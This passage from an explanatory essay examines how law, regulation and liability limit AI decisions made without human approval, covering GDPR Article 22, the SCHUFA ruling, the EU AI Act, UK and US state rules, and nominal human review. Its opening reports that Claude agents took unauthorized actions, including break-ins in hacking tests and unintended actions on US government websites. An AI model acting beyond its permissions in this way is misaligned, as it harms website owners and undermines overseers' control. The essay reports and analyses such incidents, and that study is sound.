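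Both companies also paused some training or slowed some releases, but Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that "neither is stopping". Governments have so far mostly applied pressure. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosures prompted the White House to direct AI firms to secure their systems. By contrast, a regulator barred Waymo from California's freeways after incidents that injured nobody.

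The tightening fits the provisional reading, but the products fit less well. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual Claude Code users on 14 August, about two weeks after it first disclosed break-ins by its models. This is defensible because the break-ins happened in hacking tests without the safeguards that customers get, and auto mode has a classifier that checks the agent's actions. Competition for customers would have led to the same decision. Many customers were more hesitant, judging by the share of respondents to VentureBeat's August survey who expected to keep human review.

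Anthropic's suspension of internet access could provide a better test, because the company tied restoring access to confidence that it can control its agents. If it restores access after publishing a measured fall in unintended actions, that will be a clear example in favor of the provisional reading. If it restores access because offline evaluations reveal too little about how agents behave on the web, it will have lifted the limit for a practical reason without solving the original problem.

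## What the law allows without a human decision

An operator can lift its own limits on AI decisions when a competitor does, but it must still follow the law. Legislation is therefore evidence of what a society permits, not just of what one company finds prudent. Laws and judgments usually state their purpose, so they also help show whether complexity, security and privacy are what confine autonomous decisions. A rule may exist because AI decisions are opaque, open to attack or intrusive, or for another reason such as fairness.

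### Article 22

The best-known rule is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

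The article has three exceptions. A company may fully automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and protects the person's interests, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or religion, face stricter conditions.

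These safeguards apply after the decision. A bank that qualifies for an exception can let a system refuse a loan without human involvement, as long as an employee reconsiders the refusal if the applicant asks. If 500 of the bank's 10,000 refusals are wrong, and one in ten of those 500 applicants asks for a person to review the decision, the other 450 wrong refusals remain in place.

Article 22 is part of a privacy law, but it does little to keep data secret. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU said the article's purpose is to protect people from the particular risks of automated processing, such as discrimination and errors. A bank that guarded Ann's data perfectly would still have to comply. Only the conditions on sensitive data closely match Liebhold's privacy argument, and they also guard against discrimination. The article also leaves out many autonomous uses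 of AI, since an agent that rewrites a company's software or reorders its stock makes no decision about a person.

### When a score is already a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, better known as the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved, was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to disclose the data it held on her and erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

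The Court disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, a bank that receives a low score refuses the loan "in almost all cases". If lenders draw that strongly on a score, calculating it already counts as an automated decision. Otherwise the agency would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't have one to give. The Court's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), calls such scoring "prohibited in principle", though the Court left the German court to decide whether national law contained a valid exception.

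The ruling makes it risky to avoid Article 22 by adding an employee who nearly always follows the machine's output. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that the city's data protection commissioner extended this point to AI the same day, observing that AI systems, like credit agencies, often do the preparatory work for decisions.

But heavy reliance on a system is an imperfect sign that employees aren't really reviewing its decisions, because careful employees will also agree with a system that is usually right. If courts looked only at how often employees agree, a more accurate system would be more likely to fall under the ban. Courts would need to know what else the employees looked at and whether they could realistically have said no.

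### What a refused customer is owed

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court interpreted this phrase in a case about an Austrian woman whose mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The operator refused her despite her good credit score, as *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) points out.

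A company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's summary of the judgment, adds that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show it to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

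This rule does rest on opacity, the first of Liebhold's reasons. A lender can meet it fairly easily for a credit model with a few inputs by rerunning the model with different figures and reporting which would have led to acceptance.

A language model that reads a whole case file is harder to reconcile with the judgment. It can write an account of its reasons, but Young's tests showed that such accounts often leave out something that changed the answer. A lender that passed one on might be describing principles the model hadn't applied. The law on explanations may therefore restrict the newest systems more than older scoring software, although no court has yet ruled on a language model's written reasons.

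### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in 2024, regulates systems according to risk. Its high-risk category includes software that analyses CVs, marks school exams or assesses loan applications (Euronews, 2025). The table lists the duties that matter most for autonomy.

| Duty | What the Act requires | Closest of Liebhold's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | People can understand the system's limits, override it and stop it, and know about automation bias | Partly complexity |
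| Accuracy | The system performs consistently, at a level its provider declares | None |
| Cybersecurity | The system resists outsiders who try to manipulate it, for example with adversarial attacks or corrupted training data | Security |
| Transparency | The organisation using the system can interpret its output | Complexity |
| Explanation | A person harmed by a decision can learn the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Complexity |

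The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve an AI system's decisions in advance. A trained employee who monitors the system and can stop it may be enough, so the Act allows autonomous decisions in a plainly managed setting. But when a system uses faces or other physical traits to identify people at a distance, the Act normally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

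Of the rules discussed here, this one comes closest to Liebhold's forecast because it covers both complexity and security. The duties don't lapse when a system builds up a good record, which fits the permanent reading. However, the European Commission can take a use off the high-risk list if the use no longer poses a significant risk.

Most of these rules are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to apply (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring and credit to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028.

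The delay was partly administrative. The easiest way for companies to prove compliance is to follow official technical standards, and the bodies writing them missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note since updated. The postponement therefore doesn't show whether AI has become easier to explain or harder to attack.

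The same law also banned some additional uses of AI and gave the EU's AI Office more enforcement powers (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes mostly cosmetic. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU has only gained time. If she is right, companies will face almost the same duties in 2027 that they avoided in 2026.

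### A European right under revision

A second digital omnibus, still under negotiation, would amend the GDPR. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changing Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of cases in which they are allowed. A company could also rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that the EU's data protection authorities wanted to keep the prohibition in principle.

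The second change would open the exception to most lenders. A strict reading of "necessary" leaves them little room to use it, because an employee can nearly always decide on a loan. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, took a middle position. Their first draft appeared to drop the restructuring of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). A later draft by the Council of the EU (2026) still phrased the article as a right but accepted the looser reading of "necessary". It added that a company with several equally effective automated methods should choose the least intrusive.

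The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Article 22 remains unchanged until the two reach a deal.

The Council has been more willing to loosen the rules on data. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), the Council's October text would presume that companies have a lawful interest in using personal data for AI. noyb is a campaign group that opposes the change, and others may read the text more narrowly. If governments relax the privacy rules for AI but keep a right to human intervention, privacy can't be the main reason for that right.

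### Britain and the American states

Britain has already loosened its rules further. It kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules took effect in February 2026. Companies no longer need a contract, a specific law or explicit consent for most automated decisions. A recruiter can let software reject most of 5,000 applicants on the basis of its legitimate interests, provided it tells them about the decision and lets them object, contest it and get a human to intervene.

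The British Act keeps the stricter rules for significant decisions based on sensitive data. An insurer that wants software to refuse cover because of someone's medical history still needs explicit consent or another narrow justification. The reform therefore kept the part of the old rules most closely connected with privacy, which gives Liebhold some support.

In the United States, the rules differ by state and by field. Laws on medical practice normally reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so Utah had to waive some of those laws for its pilots. Such licensing rules are older than AI and would apply even to a fully explainable and secure chatbot.

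Since January 2025, California's Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred health insurers from letting AI deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional has to make that decision.

In 2024, Colorado passed the broadest state law on consequential AI decisions. It mainly addressed discrimination, and gave people a chance to appeal an adverse decision, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature later postponed its start from February to June 2026. Legislators have pressed for changes ever since it passed, so the text may have changed.

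The newer state laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, regulate developers. California requires them to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require such reports within 72 hours. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. None of these duties stops a bank from letting a model decide loan applications without a human decision, though the reports may help the bank judge whether to do so.

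On balance, European legislators are making it easier for machines to decide alone, while keeping most of people's rights to challenge the result. But the Court of Justice has interpreted the existing rules strictly, and American law is not moving in a single direction. The law is therefore shifting from prior approval towards correction afterwards, which is a looser form of management but still stricter than the rules for a human loan officer.

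### Whether the human review is real

A right to human review gives people little protection if the reviewer simply approves the software's decision. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used software to reject over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna replied that the system was meant to speed up payment for routine procedures, but no doctor can assess a patient's case in 1.2 seconds.

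Courts can find that human involvement in a decision was too slight to count. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber said employees had been involved, but the court found their role little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

Legislators and regulators have started to define genuine human involvement. The British Act requires it to be "meaningful" and makes companies consider how far a decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. California's privacy regulator has issued rules that bind businesses from January 2027. They require a human reviewer to know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

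These definitions cover the reviewer's knowledge and powers, but not how many errors the reviewer catches. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment had the expertise and authority a regulator would want, and still followed much of the wrong advice. A better test would be to add 50 cases with known errors to a reviewer's queue. If the reviewer caught only two, the review would be nominal, even if the reviewer met the definitions.

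Without such tests, nobody knows how much legally required review is more than a formality. The experiments and the Cigna case suggest that much of it is weak when one person handles many similar cases quickly. Review is probably stronger when a refused applicant asks for reconsideration, because the reviewer then has a specific complaint and often new information.

### Liability as a rival explanation

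An internet pioneer in the 2022 canvassing argued that developers are not paid for a risk they cannot insure. Suppose a company sells software that reads medical scans for $5 each, and one scan in 100,000 leads to a $1 million payout. The expected payout is $10 per scan, so a company that bears it loses money on average. If a doctor signs each report and the doctor's insurer pays, the company makes a profit, so it has reason to require the signature even if its software makes fewer mistakes than the doctor.

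This explains some patterns better than opacity does. Credit scores and AI diagnoses can be equally hard to explain, yet lenders automated their decisions long ago and hospitals mostly did not. Borrowers who are wrongly refused rarely sue, while a wrongly treated patient may win large damages. But injuries are worse than refusals, so a cautious hospital might want a doctor's approval even if nobody could sue it.

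Insurance normally makes such risks bearable by pooling them. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, an insurer can expect to pay about $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If the companies all use the same model and any failure hits all of them at once, the average is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other, which could bankrupt it.

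Some insurers have responded by excluding AI from coverage. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to offer such exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them yet.

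Other insurers saw a business opportunity. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by faulty AI tools. The policy pays if a system performs worse than expected, such as when a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched the same year, audits agents against a safety standard and links insurance to the result. Such insurance fits the provisional reading, because a system with a proven record should be cheaper to insure and so easier to leave unsupervised.

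The law can also settle who pays for injuries. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer compensates people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. Victims don't have to prove what went wrong in the software, and no one has to watch the road just so that a person can be held liable.

However, liability is partly connected to Liebhold's reasons. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove a defect, a court can presume the defect exists when that is likely enough. Opaque software can therefore cost its maker more in court. Attacks also lead to claims, and an insurer worried about them may require payment caps or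 human approval before it offers cover.

The directive covers death, injury, property damage and lost data, but not a refused loan on its own. Liability will therefore put the most pressure on AI in medicine and transport, and much less on AI in lending and hiring. If hospitals stopped requiring a doctor to sign off on the software's decisions soon after cheap insurance became available, with no change in how well anyone could explain the software, that would be good evidence that liability was why they had kept the requirement.
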